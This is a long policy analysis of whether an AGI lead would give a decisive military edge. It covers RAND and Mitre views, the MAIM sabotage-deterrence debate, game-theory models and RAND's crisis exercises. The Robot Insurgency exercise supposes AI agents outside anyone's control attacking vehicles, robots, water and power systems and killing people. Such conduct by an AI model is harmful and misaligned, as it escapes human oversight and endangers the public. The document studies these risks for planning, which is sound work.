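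The RAND team expects armed forces to keep "mission command", in which senior leaders set the aims and local units choose how to achieve them, rather than move to a single AI general or fully independent swarms. Front-line units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't. AI can help both to think, but it can't give them information they are missing because a radio link is broken.

In cybersecurity, the team hopes that AI will write software with fewer flaws, which would help defenders more than attackers. The leader in AI would then gain more in defense than in offense. But an AI system that guards a network is also a target, and an intruder who takes it over may gain access to everything it protects.

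### Inventing a technology and using it

In all four competitions, the outcome depends heavily on how armed forces reorganise. Mitre cited to the senators Michael Horowitz's view that adoption matters more than invention. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) uses the aircraft carrier as an example. Britain's Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, but because it was the world's best at using battleships, it first saw carrier aircraft as spotters for battleship guns. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare.

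Under Horowitz's "adoption capacity" theory, how quickly a military innovation spreads depends on its cost and on how much an organisation has to change to use it. A cheap innovation based on commercial technology spreads quickly. One that threatens the status of senior officers, such as fighter pilots in an air force, spreads slowly even among countries that can afford it. Horowitz says a first-mover advantage would be larger if the important military uses came out of secret defence research, or if only the richest countries could pay for the computing power.

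The 2018 article deals with narrow AI, which does one kind of task. Horowitz, who was a Pentagon official under President Biden, extended its argument to AGI in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*. He doubts that there will be a single identifiable AGI moment, and worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while China's armed forces adopt them faster. But he accepts that an AGI equivalent to 10,000 tireless Einsteins would bring many breakthroughs, possibly including materials harder for radar to detect and new ways of finding submarines.

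So far, leads in AI models have been short. Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute, estimates that the best models are about three months ahead of the best ones anyone can download. He therefore thinks the advantage goes to whoever can field the technology fastest, and cites a Pentagon directive to integrate commercial models within 30 days of their release. Rivals can also train their own systems on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. Elbaum (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that they can do this without breaking into any American network.

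But distillation works only on a model the rival can query, and a government probably wouldn't give the public access to an AGI it used to design weapons. Computing power is harder to copy. According to Foreign Affairs, American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10 percent. Dotterrer says the computing needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a country with a seventh of the leader's computing power could match the leader's present performance in about 1.8 years (ln 7 / ln 3), though the leader would have improved by then. A one-year lead is therefore a reasonable assumption, and a lead of decades would need another cause.

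Being first also has disadvantages. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND perspective, Jackson (2026) argues that the benefits of AGI would build up over time and that accidents would reduce them. Suppose the first country gains 10 points a year from AGI but loses 4 to accidents, while a more careful country starts two years later and gains 10 a year but loses only 1. Six years after the first country starts, the second has caught up, and both have 36 points. This argument works for economic competition, but not if the first country uses its two-year lead to disarm its rival.

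### The limits of genius and speed

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that even a much more intelligent commander could win so quickly. In his Perry World House essay, he points out that enemies in war avoid being predictable. Suppose an attack succeeds 90 percent of the time on an undefended route and 30 percent of the time on a defended one, and the defender chooses which of two routes to defend by tossing a coin. The attacker then succeeds 60 percent of the time whichever route it takes. An AGI can't improve on this by choosing its route more carefully, though it might raise both success rates by designing better weapons.

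Weisiger gives the example of Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The German plan was brilliant, but if the French and British had understood it sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the German army. Even the best gamble an AGI might find could still fail. Weisiger also expects early military AGI to have blind spots that a determined enemy could find.

In Ukraine, drones led to jamming and to netting over roads, and jamming led to drones guided through fibre-optic cable. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to provoke similar responses. Any system that works well also becomes the enemy's main target, and modern firepower destroys it. Weisiger therefore thinks an AGI-equipped force would be limited by how fast factories can replace its losses. Even if it made decisions in milliseconds, an army that lost 1,000 drones a day and built 200 would soon have few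 left.

### If AI speeds up its own research

These arguments assume that research, factories and armed forces keep roughly their present pace. The best reply is that AGI would change that pace. An AI system that improves its own design could widen a small lead before anyone copied it, and then speed up the design, testing and production of weapons. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that even a narrow lead could prove decisive if progress leads to self-improving superintelligence, but that adoption matters more if progress is limited and uneven. Some people in defence institutions expect the more dramatic outcome. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, predicts "immediate and total disruption" to strategic thought and the future of war.

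Suppose a country is one year ahead of its rival when AGI makes its research ten times as fast, and the rival gets the same boost a year later. In that year, the leader does research that would have taken ten years at the old pace. The rival is still only one year behind on the calendar, but the research gap is ten times as large. A three-month lead would grow to two and a half years of research at the old pace.

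Mazarr anticipates part of this, writing that biology, "broader scientific discovery" and strategic decision-making are too complex and too subject to chance for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. The AI results of 2026 suggest that he was too pessimistic about discoveries that people can check with a proof or a computer. Anthropic's lattice results were new mathematics on problems that specialists had studied for decades. They did not take years to produce, and outside cryptographers assessed the main attack within about two weeks. AI-assisted searching also caused most of the year's surge in known software flaws.

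He also predicted that many advances would take years to bring a tangible advantage, and that prediction has held up better. The lattice attack is still far from breaking the current standards, so it gives nobody access to a rival's messages. Biologists have to grow cells and weapons engineers have to test hardware, and progress in mathematics is weak evidence of how far AI can shorten that work.

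### A one-year lead on a calendar

Whether a lead in AGI becomes a military lead depends heavily on how fast the leader can field new weapons. In a hypothetical case, Country A gets AGI in month 0 and starts work on a weapon that could disarm Country B. B gets AGI in month 12 and starts work on a countermeasure that takes 24 months, so its defence is ready in month 36. If A needs five years to field the weapon, it is ready in month 60, two years after B's defence. If AI cuts that time to six months, B is exposed for two and a half years. These development times are assumptions, since real ones vary widely.

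| A's weapon | B's countermeasure | Weapon ready | Defence ready | B exposed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 5 years | Takes 2 years, needs AGI | Month 60 | Month 36 | No time |
| Takes 6 months | Takes 2 years, needs AGI | Month 6 | Month 36 | 30 months |
| Takes 6 months | Takes 6 months, needs AGI | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 months |
| Takes 6 months | Takes 1 year, starts in month 0 without AGI | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months |

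When B has to wait for its own AGI, it is exposed for A's lead plus B's response time, minus the time A takes to field the weapon. With a one-year lead and a two-year response, A gains nothing unless it can field the weapon in under three years. If research and design take two of the original five years, an AGI that did them instantly would only cut the total to three. To reach six months, it would also have to speed up testing, factories and training enormously. Automated factories might eventually do this, but someone would have to build them first.

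Some military improvements take far less than five years because the hardware already exists. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, told ChinaTalk that average Ukrainian drone pilots hit their targets perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the time, and that AI guidance over the last few hundred metres raises this above 80 percent. Operators need only about half an hour of training.

Better analysis of existing satellite images is the closest nuclear equivalent, because the attacker would already own the satellites and the missiles. A six-month cycle is most believable in this case, and B might not see any construction that would warn it. B could still reduce its exposure by dispersing its forces before either country had AGI.

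## Why do analysts plan for a disarming advantage they doubt?

A government that disperses its missiles before anyone has AGI is paying to protect itself against a weapon that may never exist. Fearon thinks fear of such a weapon is misplaced. Several RAND researchers share at least some of his doubts but still want Washington to prepare, mainly because a rival might believe the weapon is possible and attack to prevent it.

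### How a belief could start a war

Karl Mueller of RAND argues in his essay for Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how fast AI is really advancing, because leaders would act on what they expected AGI to do. He is concerned with preventive attack, in which a state uses force now to stop a threat it expects later. The attacker might target data centres, chip factories, power supplies or AI researchers, with methods ranging from missile strikes to subtle sabotage.

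Analysts plan for a disarming advantage they doubt because leaders act on their own estimate of the danger, even if it is wrong. In the Taiwan example, acting first looked better when p × L was greater than R, where p is the leaders' estimate of the chance of being disarmed, L is the loss from being disarmed, and R is the loss from acting first. If the real chance is one in 1,000 but leaders believe it is one in three, they will act on the one in three.

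How much a country would lose by attacking matters just as much. Suppose L is 100 and an attack would remove the danger. A war that would bring a loss of 80 makes sense only to leaders who think they are more than 80 percent likely to be disarmed, but a deniable cyberattack that would bring a loss of 2 makes sense at any likelihood above 2 percent. Mueller therefore expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, and worries more about small or hidden attacks that could escalate.

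He doesn't predict that any of this will happen. AI would have to give leaders a motive to attack, and deterrence would have to fail, which it has seldom done between major powers in the past 80 years. China might also prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work and apply it better, in which case wrecking their laboratories would be counterproductive. But he cites Japan in 1941 as a country that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling much the same if they were about to lose the race decisively. Predd and colleagues report that participants in RAND's exercises who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses.

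Mueller advises the country in the lead to avoid overselling what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that the US government has little influence over such claims, because AI companies have strong reasons to make large promises to investors. The advice is also awkward for RAND, since Mitre's proposed search for pathways to a wonder weapon could alarm Beijing.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, is more worried. In the same collection, he writes that if a state thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent, the "perceived imperative to strike first" could become overwhelming, even with incomplete information. The Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas about deterrence and ways to communicate, but Brundage thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. He expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer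 task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks the long wait for AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. In what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got, so they tend to assume the worst, as the United States and the Soviet Union often did between 1945 and 1962. Rivals' progress is harder to judge with AI than it was with nuclear weapons, because it is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters and can't be counted like missiles. Kreps proposes getting through the period quickly, with enough published test results and information about computing power for rivals to follow one another's progress. AGI itself might then help leaders foresee how a crisis would unfold.

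Kreps also expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, so by her own argument the dangerous period could last for decades. Brundage also objects to the remedy, because he thinks haste already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Openness about commercial models might not reassure anyone. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the collection, warn that visible commercial progress could help conceal military work.

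### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that states will be tempted to attack one another's AI projects, and try to turn that temptation into deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under their "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, any state that aggressively attempts to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The sabotage might start with covert operations that spoil a model's training. In Delaney's restatement, it could extend to physical strikes on data centres and their energy infrastructure.

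Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that MAIM will become the "default regime". According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, keeping it stable requires further steps, including clear rules for escalation, openness about AI infrastructure and data centres built away from cities.

Mazarr, Mueller and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman criticised the proposal in March 2025, and Mazarr has since restated their objections. They don't find the threat credible, because neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They see no obvious threshold at which to attack, and doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. They add that a country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could block the attack. Each side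 would also watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could create a hair-trigger balance.

They also argue that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a country that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 100, giving up is worth nothing, and sabotage stops a racing country nine times out of ten. Racing then has an expected gain of 10. The threat works only if an attack would cause losses beyond the programme itself, such as wasted investment or wider damage. In this example, those extra losses would have to be greater than about 11, since 0.9 × 11.1 is roughly 10.

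Some of these objections seem to conflict. If neither country can carry out the threat, it is hard to see why the balance would be on a hair trigger. The likely explanation is that limited sabotage is easy but decisive sabotage is hard, so a frightened government might provoke its rival without stopping the project. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* describes a worse possibility, in which Chinese leaders might calculate that a limited conventional attack, or even a small nuclear one, would disrupt an American project without bringing full nuclear retaliation.

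Writers on AI safety have made similar criticisms. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, concludes that MAIM in its present form doesn't meet the usual conditions for deterrence. These include a clear red line and a credible threat of consequences for crossing it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments couldn't observe one another's progress as well as MAIM requires.

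In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. Governments would misjudge one another's progress and be tempted to strike whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. They say the proposal would make the situation safer by adding warnings, graduated steps and inspections. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM has states act before the danger arrives, so it doesn't depend on retaliation or even on the victim knowing who was responsible.

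The red line Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could pull decisively ahead when the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a short lead into an enormous one. They add that deterrence can work without exact red lines. The United States has never said precisely how destructive a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to bring nuclear retaliation, and nobody has tested the limit.

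Hendrycks and Khoja say a country that races anyway would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. They think data centres are easy targets because their size and heat make them hard to hide underground.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the temptation to strike doesn't depend on MAIM. But adopting it as doctrine would give both governments a reason to prepare such attacks and to expect them. Their red line is also hard to see from outside, because companies already use AI to help with AI research, and the change from helping with that research to running it could happen in software inside an existing building. A satellite could measure the building's heat but couldn't show whether people or AI were writing the code. How long a government would have to respond is uncertain. One critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion might take days or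 weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months or years.

Inspections could help with all of this, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspectors with enough access to verify an agreement on AI would also learn military and commercial secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to make governments accept inspections eventually. A government would find that hard to accept if the inspectors' country had just put one of its data centres out of action.

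### RAND's alternatives

Mazarr's own proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", is close to the reverse of MAIM. Because he expects progress to be gradual, he wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI programmes. Washington would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and make sure it did not fall far behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, which means hiding, dispersing and defending AI facilities, protecting critical infrastructure, and practising how to keep essential services running when systems fail. An attacker would have to expect that its attack would not cripple the victim and that the victim would retaliate. Mazarr points out that nuclear deterrence worked this way in the Cold War, and that MAIM reverses it by making the first strike routine.

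Mazarr therefore disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja about whether data centres should be protected. Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals' projects to stay visible and vulnerable, and would treat an effort to harden them as a sign of belligerence, while Mazarr wants data centres to be concealed and hard to destroy. Mueller observes that a country can't maximise both protection and the reassurance that comes from being vulnerable. Mazarr's plan has some of this tension, since he also wants the United States to offer transparency.

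Frelinger and Mueller's *AGI Rideout* (April 2026) focuses more on military countermeasures. In nuclear strategy, to "ride out" an attack is to absorb it before responding. Frelinger and Mueller want to make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons evolve. Their priority is to avoid disaster however AI develops and to leave future leaders as many options as possible. They don't offer a plan for winning the race or slowing it.

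In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) think AI could surprise a government this decade, as other events surprised previous presidents. The September 11 attacks ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of a "stable and predictable" relationship with Moscow. Officials could see the forces behind such events but had mostly not planned for the hardest versions of them. Chorev and Predd want AI optimists and sceptics to prepare for the same emergencies, though despite the title they don't ask officials to believe the worst forecast.

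The four approaches would lead to different actions if a wonder weapon did appear. Suppose American intelligence learns that a Chinese AI system can track American missile submarines, and that within six months China will have enough weapons at sea to sink them.

Under MAIM, the president would order sabotage of the system or of the data centres that run it. This might remove or at least postpone the danger. But if China had copied the software to other sites, the sabotage could fail. Beijing would then know that Washington was trying to disable its new weapon, and might use it sooner.

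Under Resilient Equilibrium, the United States would have promised not to attack Chinese AI, and the president would have to decide whether to keep the promise. American AI would at least be close enough behind China's to help look for a countermeasure. Mazarr writes that his strategy has "shock absorbers" for moments that feel like a brink, but they would help less against this threat than against most others, because protecting data centres does not hide submarines.

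Rideout fits this case best because the navy would already have been working on decoys, quieter operations or ways to blind the sensors, but it would still fail if every countermeasure took two years. Chorev and Predd's contingency planning would save time in Washington because officials would already have settled who decides and what the options are, but the plan could use only existing forces.

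Many of the preparations are worth having even if the weapon never appears. Mueller singles out the ability to identify who carried out a hidden attack, and notes that making an AI industry more resilient usually threatens nobody. Even a very small chance of being disarmed can also justify preparing. If the chance is 1 percent, a measure that would halve the damage is worth buying if it costs less than half a percent of that damage. An analyst can therefore agree with most of Fearon's argument and still recommend putting more bombers on alert. Bombing a data centre is much harder to justify at the same odds, because the attack could start the war it was meant to prevent.

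### What the game theory depends on

Philip Root's June 2026 RAND paper models a single round of the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both countries choose sabotage. The payoffs below are invented for illustration and are not Root's. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| US cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
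| US sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. Sabotage is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 1 each, though both would have got 3 by cooperating. The result depends only on the order of the payoffs, so it would be the same if the 4 were 40.

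The order is an assumption, however. If other countries would punish an unprovoked attack so heavily that sabotaging a cooperative rival was worth only 2, each government would do better to cooperate whenever it thought the other was more than 50 percent likely to do so. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone helps. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, argues that building nuclear weapons may be a Prisoner's Dilemma, while deciding whether to use them is closer to a Stag Hunt.

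A wonder weapon can undo this. Suppose each country that sabotages has a chance p of getting a weapon worth 100 to it. Sabotaging a cooperative rival is then worth 2 + 100p, which is more than 3 when p is above 1 percent, and the Prisoner's Dilemma returns. If leaders believed that nuclear retaliation would still limit what they could do with the weapon, they might value it at only 10, and p would have to be above 10 percent. Fearon's argument would therefore make cooperation easier, but only if leaders on both sides accepted it.

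Fear of being attacked first can lead a government to pre-empt even when both governments would rather cooperate. In the earlier Stag Hunt without the weapon, a government needed to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would cooperate before cooperation made sense. If a country caught off guard by a first strike loses 10 instead of getting 0, that threshold rises to about 92 percent (11/12).

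Root finds that repeated play makes competition worse too. Repetition alone can't do this, because the players can always keep doing what they would have done in a single round. Something else must weaken the threat to punish betrayal. A wonder weapon can weaken it, as the one-in-twenty example showed, and so can a known end date. If both governments knew that the race would end in year five, neither could be punished afterwards, so both would sabotage that year. Good behaviour in year four would then earn nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

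Root's last version of the game adds risks that build up for both countries, such as misuse of AI and systems that don't do what their developers intended. He finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of dangerous AI. In the original table, sabotage is always worth 1 point more than cooperation. If each country that sabotages also adds a chance of a disaster that takes 100 points from each country, cooperation becomes the better choice once that added chance is above 1 percent.

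With the wonder weapon included, the gain from sabotage is 1 + 100p − 100d whatever the rival does, where p is the chance of a wonder weapon and d is the added chance of a disaster. Leaders who put p at 5 percent and d at 3 percent would choose sabotage, but they would cooperate if the two figures were swapped, and neither government can measure either probability. An earlier RAND study of the race gave a similar picture. According to the summary in RAND's December 2025 newsletter, the choice could depend on whether the two governments think the risks of rushing outweigh the benefits of being first.

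## What did participants do in RAND's exercises on AGI crises?

Root's model takes as given leaders' judgements of how likely a wonder weapon is. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, officials and analysts spend two hours deciding what to tell a president during an AI crisis, and researchers can listen to them form such judgements.

The method is much older than the debate about AGI. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers had already used "The Day After" exercises to study nuclear proliferation when they adapted them in 1995 to attacks on information systems. RAND thinks Washington probably can't deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance and will instead respond to one incident after another, so it uses the AGI exercises to try to find out beforehand what officials would want to know and have.

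### How a session works

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in most detail. Participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. Each player represents the interests of an assigned office but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

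An expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers questions. The players then discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players reconsider their earlier advice and advise the president again. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

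Notetakers write down what the players say and any needs they imply. RAND analysts who watched then look for the judgements the advice depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", they wanted ready. The results are therefore the analysts' interpretation of several conversations. Smith and colleagues often report how many sessions a subject came up in, but not how many players held a particular view.

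Rich Girven of RAND reported that by October 2025 his team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. If each session lasted two hours, the average was about 13 or 14 players.

The four Robot Insurgency sessions had 50 places. Current or former senior officials filled seven, government staff filled ten, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33, including 15 filled by junior analysts. One session had only current and former officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts. The officials included former deputy secretaries and people from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. RAND looked for people whose offices dealt with AI or who had shown an interest in it, so the players probably knew more about AI than a typical cabinet would.

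RAND also ran exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In the scenario, criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, so the exercises offer little evidence about rivalry between states.

### Two Moonshots

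The Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times, is about a race between national programmes. Players read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

Both turns depend on claims the players can't check. China's leaders may have set a deadline that their engineers can't meet, and a company asking for public money has a reason to exaggerate. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to be able to assess such claims and to work out quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage.

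The players also argued about what was holding American companies back. They often recommended more capital and looser energy regulation, and saw opportunities to give the companies sensitive or even classified data. But anyone who stole a model trained on that data might be able to extract some of it.

Participants disagreed about what China would gain by getting AGI first, and this affected how much risk they were willing to take. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI endangering humanity wanted to hold back the Chinese programme or speed up the American one. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

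How much time players thought they had depended partly on what they meant by AGI. A system that does office work as well as people would give a government some time to think, but one that can rapidly improve itself might not. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a response so aggressive that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures.

This is worrying because those procedures include checking whether the claim is true. Suppose the president's advisers think the company has a 20 percent chance of being right, and a two-week test would confirm a real AGI 90 percent of the time and wrongly confirm a lesser system 10 percent of the time. Passing the test would raise the chance that the system was real AGI to about 69 percent (0.18 / 0.26), and failing would lower it to under 3 percent. That information seems worth waiting two weeks for unless you think the race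 will be over by then, so the players most convinced that AGI would be decisive would be the least willing to wait.

### Cyber Surprise

RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, the subject of a March 2026 report, comes closest to Mitre's wonder weapon. In it, China suddenly gains an AI advantage in cyber operations. The US president could try to steal the Chinese model, disrupt it or build an equivalent, and would also have to decide what to tell allies and the public.

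The options conflict with one another. American spies have to stay hidden in Chinese networks to steal the model, and disrupting it would probably expose them. A stolen copy would help American defenders find the flaws that China could exploit, but China would still have the original. Building an equivalent is the least provocative choice, but it leaves the United States vulnerable until its own model is ready.

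If the United States needs six months to build its own model, and its spies have a 40 percent chance of delivering a working copy of the Chinese one after one month, trying both at once would leave it exposed for four months on average (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 6). If it instead tries a sabotage operation with a 50 percent chance of disabling the Chinese model for the whole six months, the average falls to three. Sabotage looks slightly better by this measure, but the average leaves out the risk that a failed attempt would persuade Beijing to use its advantage while it still had it.

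Disclosure involves a similar trade-off. Software companies can't repair flaws they don't know about, and there is reason to warn Japan too, because American forces in the Pacific depend on its ports, power and telephone networks. But if companies suddenly repaired exactly the flaws China was exploiting, Beijing would know that someone had seen its tools. A leak also becomes more likely as more governments learn the secret. If each of five allies independently had a 5 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 23 percent (1 − 0.95^5).

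Disclosing the flaws is easier to justify if the government is unlikely to steal the model anyway, because it then has less secret access to protect. Disclosure also does more good before China has used the flaws to plant programs that would survive the repairs. Even if China had a large lead in cyber operations, the United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, unless the model could also disable nuclear command.

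### An attack without a known attacker

Players in Robot Insurgency had to give advice before they knew who was attacking. In the scenario, a cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control.

In the first turn, players said that a Chinese attack would be an act of war and would call for an assertive response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were behind the attack, players wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was behind it, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

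An example with invented losses shows what good attribution would be worth. For simplicity, it leaves out the terrorists.

| Response | Loss if China attacked | Loss if a rogue AI attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 20 | 100 |
| Cooperate with China | 70 | 20 |
| Strengthen defences and wait | 40 | 40 |

If the two explanations are equally likely, mobilising has an expected loss of 60, cooperating 45 and waiting 40. Waiting is best when the chance that China did it is between 40 and 75 percent. If investigators could identify the attacker immediately, the president could always choose the right response and the loss would be 20.

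The players looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible for the attack. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action. A government might therefore become less patient when it most needed time to investigate.

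Many players thought the United States was badly prepared. They wanted experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, probably with help from AI companies, and a plan for shutting down compromised machines without shutting down everything. They also wanted backups for essential services and military options to deter other states from taking advantage of the confusion. In one session, players pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks the government needed to organise its response.

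Players in every session thought it would help to set up a back channel to China before any such crisis. The channel would cost very little compared with most of the other items. It might also help with attribution, but Chinese officials would have to offer evidence, because they would deny responsibility whether or not they were guilty.

### Nuclear weapons in the discussions

Smith and colleagues record no discussion of nuclear forces in Robot Insurgency, even though players considered confronting a nuclear power over what they might call an act of war. The closest they report is a suggestion to use electromagnetic pulse weapons against the rogue AI. Either a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere or a much smaller non-nuclear device could produce such a pulse, and Smith and colleagues don't specify which the players meant.

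Escalation came up more directly in Two Moonshots. Predd and colleagues write that players' views of first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered options that could undermine "strategic and crisis stability", terms strategists normally use for relations between nuclear powers. Some players were therefore prepared to consider giving up a little nuclear safety for a better position in AI.

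*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar biological weapons. RAND ran ten sessions with 119 participants. The main issues included where the thresholds for escalation and deterrence lay, and whether AI had changed biological threats fundamentally or only made existing ones worse.

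Robot Insurgency does not show that real officials would forget about nuclear weapons. The players had two hours and a briefing about rogue software, robots and power stations. At a real meeting about sending forces to the Taiwan Strait, someone would presumably describe the state of China's nuclear forces. RAND could test how much that information matters by telling half the groups that Chinese missile launchers had left their garrisons.

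### How far to trust the results

The exercises are good evidence of how informed Americans reason when told that a rival is about to gain an advantage, but not that the advantage is possible. Players are told in the briefing to assume that a Chinese cyber weapon exists, so they would have the same discussion even if no AI could ever build it. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness".

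Some of the findings also follow from the way RAND wrote the scenarios. Players who don't know who attacked them will naturally ask for better attribution, and players who hear an unverified claim about AGI will ask for better verification. Agreement between sessions is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if only half of all possible groups would raise a subject, there is a 6 percent chance that all four Robot Insurgency groups would raise it (0.5^4). The capabilities that players listed are hard to rank because nobody had to pay for any of them.

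Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage tended to favour aggressive responses. This is the most useful result for the wider debate, since it fits Mueller's worry about preventive attacks. But the preference may partly explain the belief, because someone who already wanted to confront China would have a reason to believe that AGI was decisive. RAND could test whether the belief affects the response by telling some groups, chosen at random, that the advantage would be lasting and others that it would be brief. If 60 percent of the first kind and 30 percent of the second recommended a risky measure, a standard test would need about 42 sessions of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, which is realistic for a team that has run hundreds.

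Smith and colleagues already plan something similar on a smaller scale. In future sessions, players may be able to identify the attacker quickly, or may face the same attack with better-protected infrastructure. This would show whether the capabilities players ask for change their advice.

The second turn was also written in advance, so players couldn't learn how Beijing would respond to their recommendations. In July 2026 CSIS tried one remedy, an exercise for members of Congress in which an AI agent called Red Kraken played China. Its designers trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations. That may help it play a hacker plausibly, but a record of hacking is a much poorer guide to what China's leaders would do if they feared losing their nuclear deterrent.

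## How does think-tank language compare with AI-community writing?

In RAND's exercises, players who believed in a first-mover advantage tended to give more aggressive advice. AI researchers, AI companies and people close to them have done much to spread that belief. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* finds that a lot of AI policy work seems to assume such an advantage without naming it. He attributes much of this to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The series was popular in government and the technology industry, and Ivanka Trump publicly recommended it.

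### Aschenbrenner and the Gulf War

In the chapter *the free world must prevail*, Aschenbrenner writes that it "seems likely" that superintelligence would let its owner destroy an adversary's nuclear forces pre-emptively. The heading above that sentence, "The military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents", is a little stronger.

Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. His example of what a technological lead can do is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but it lost the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's lead in military technology at 20 to 30 years, and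 thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

He suggests three ways to counter nuclear forces. Better sensors and analysis could find mobile launchers and even today's quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could cross the border unseen and sabotage the weapons. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

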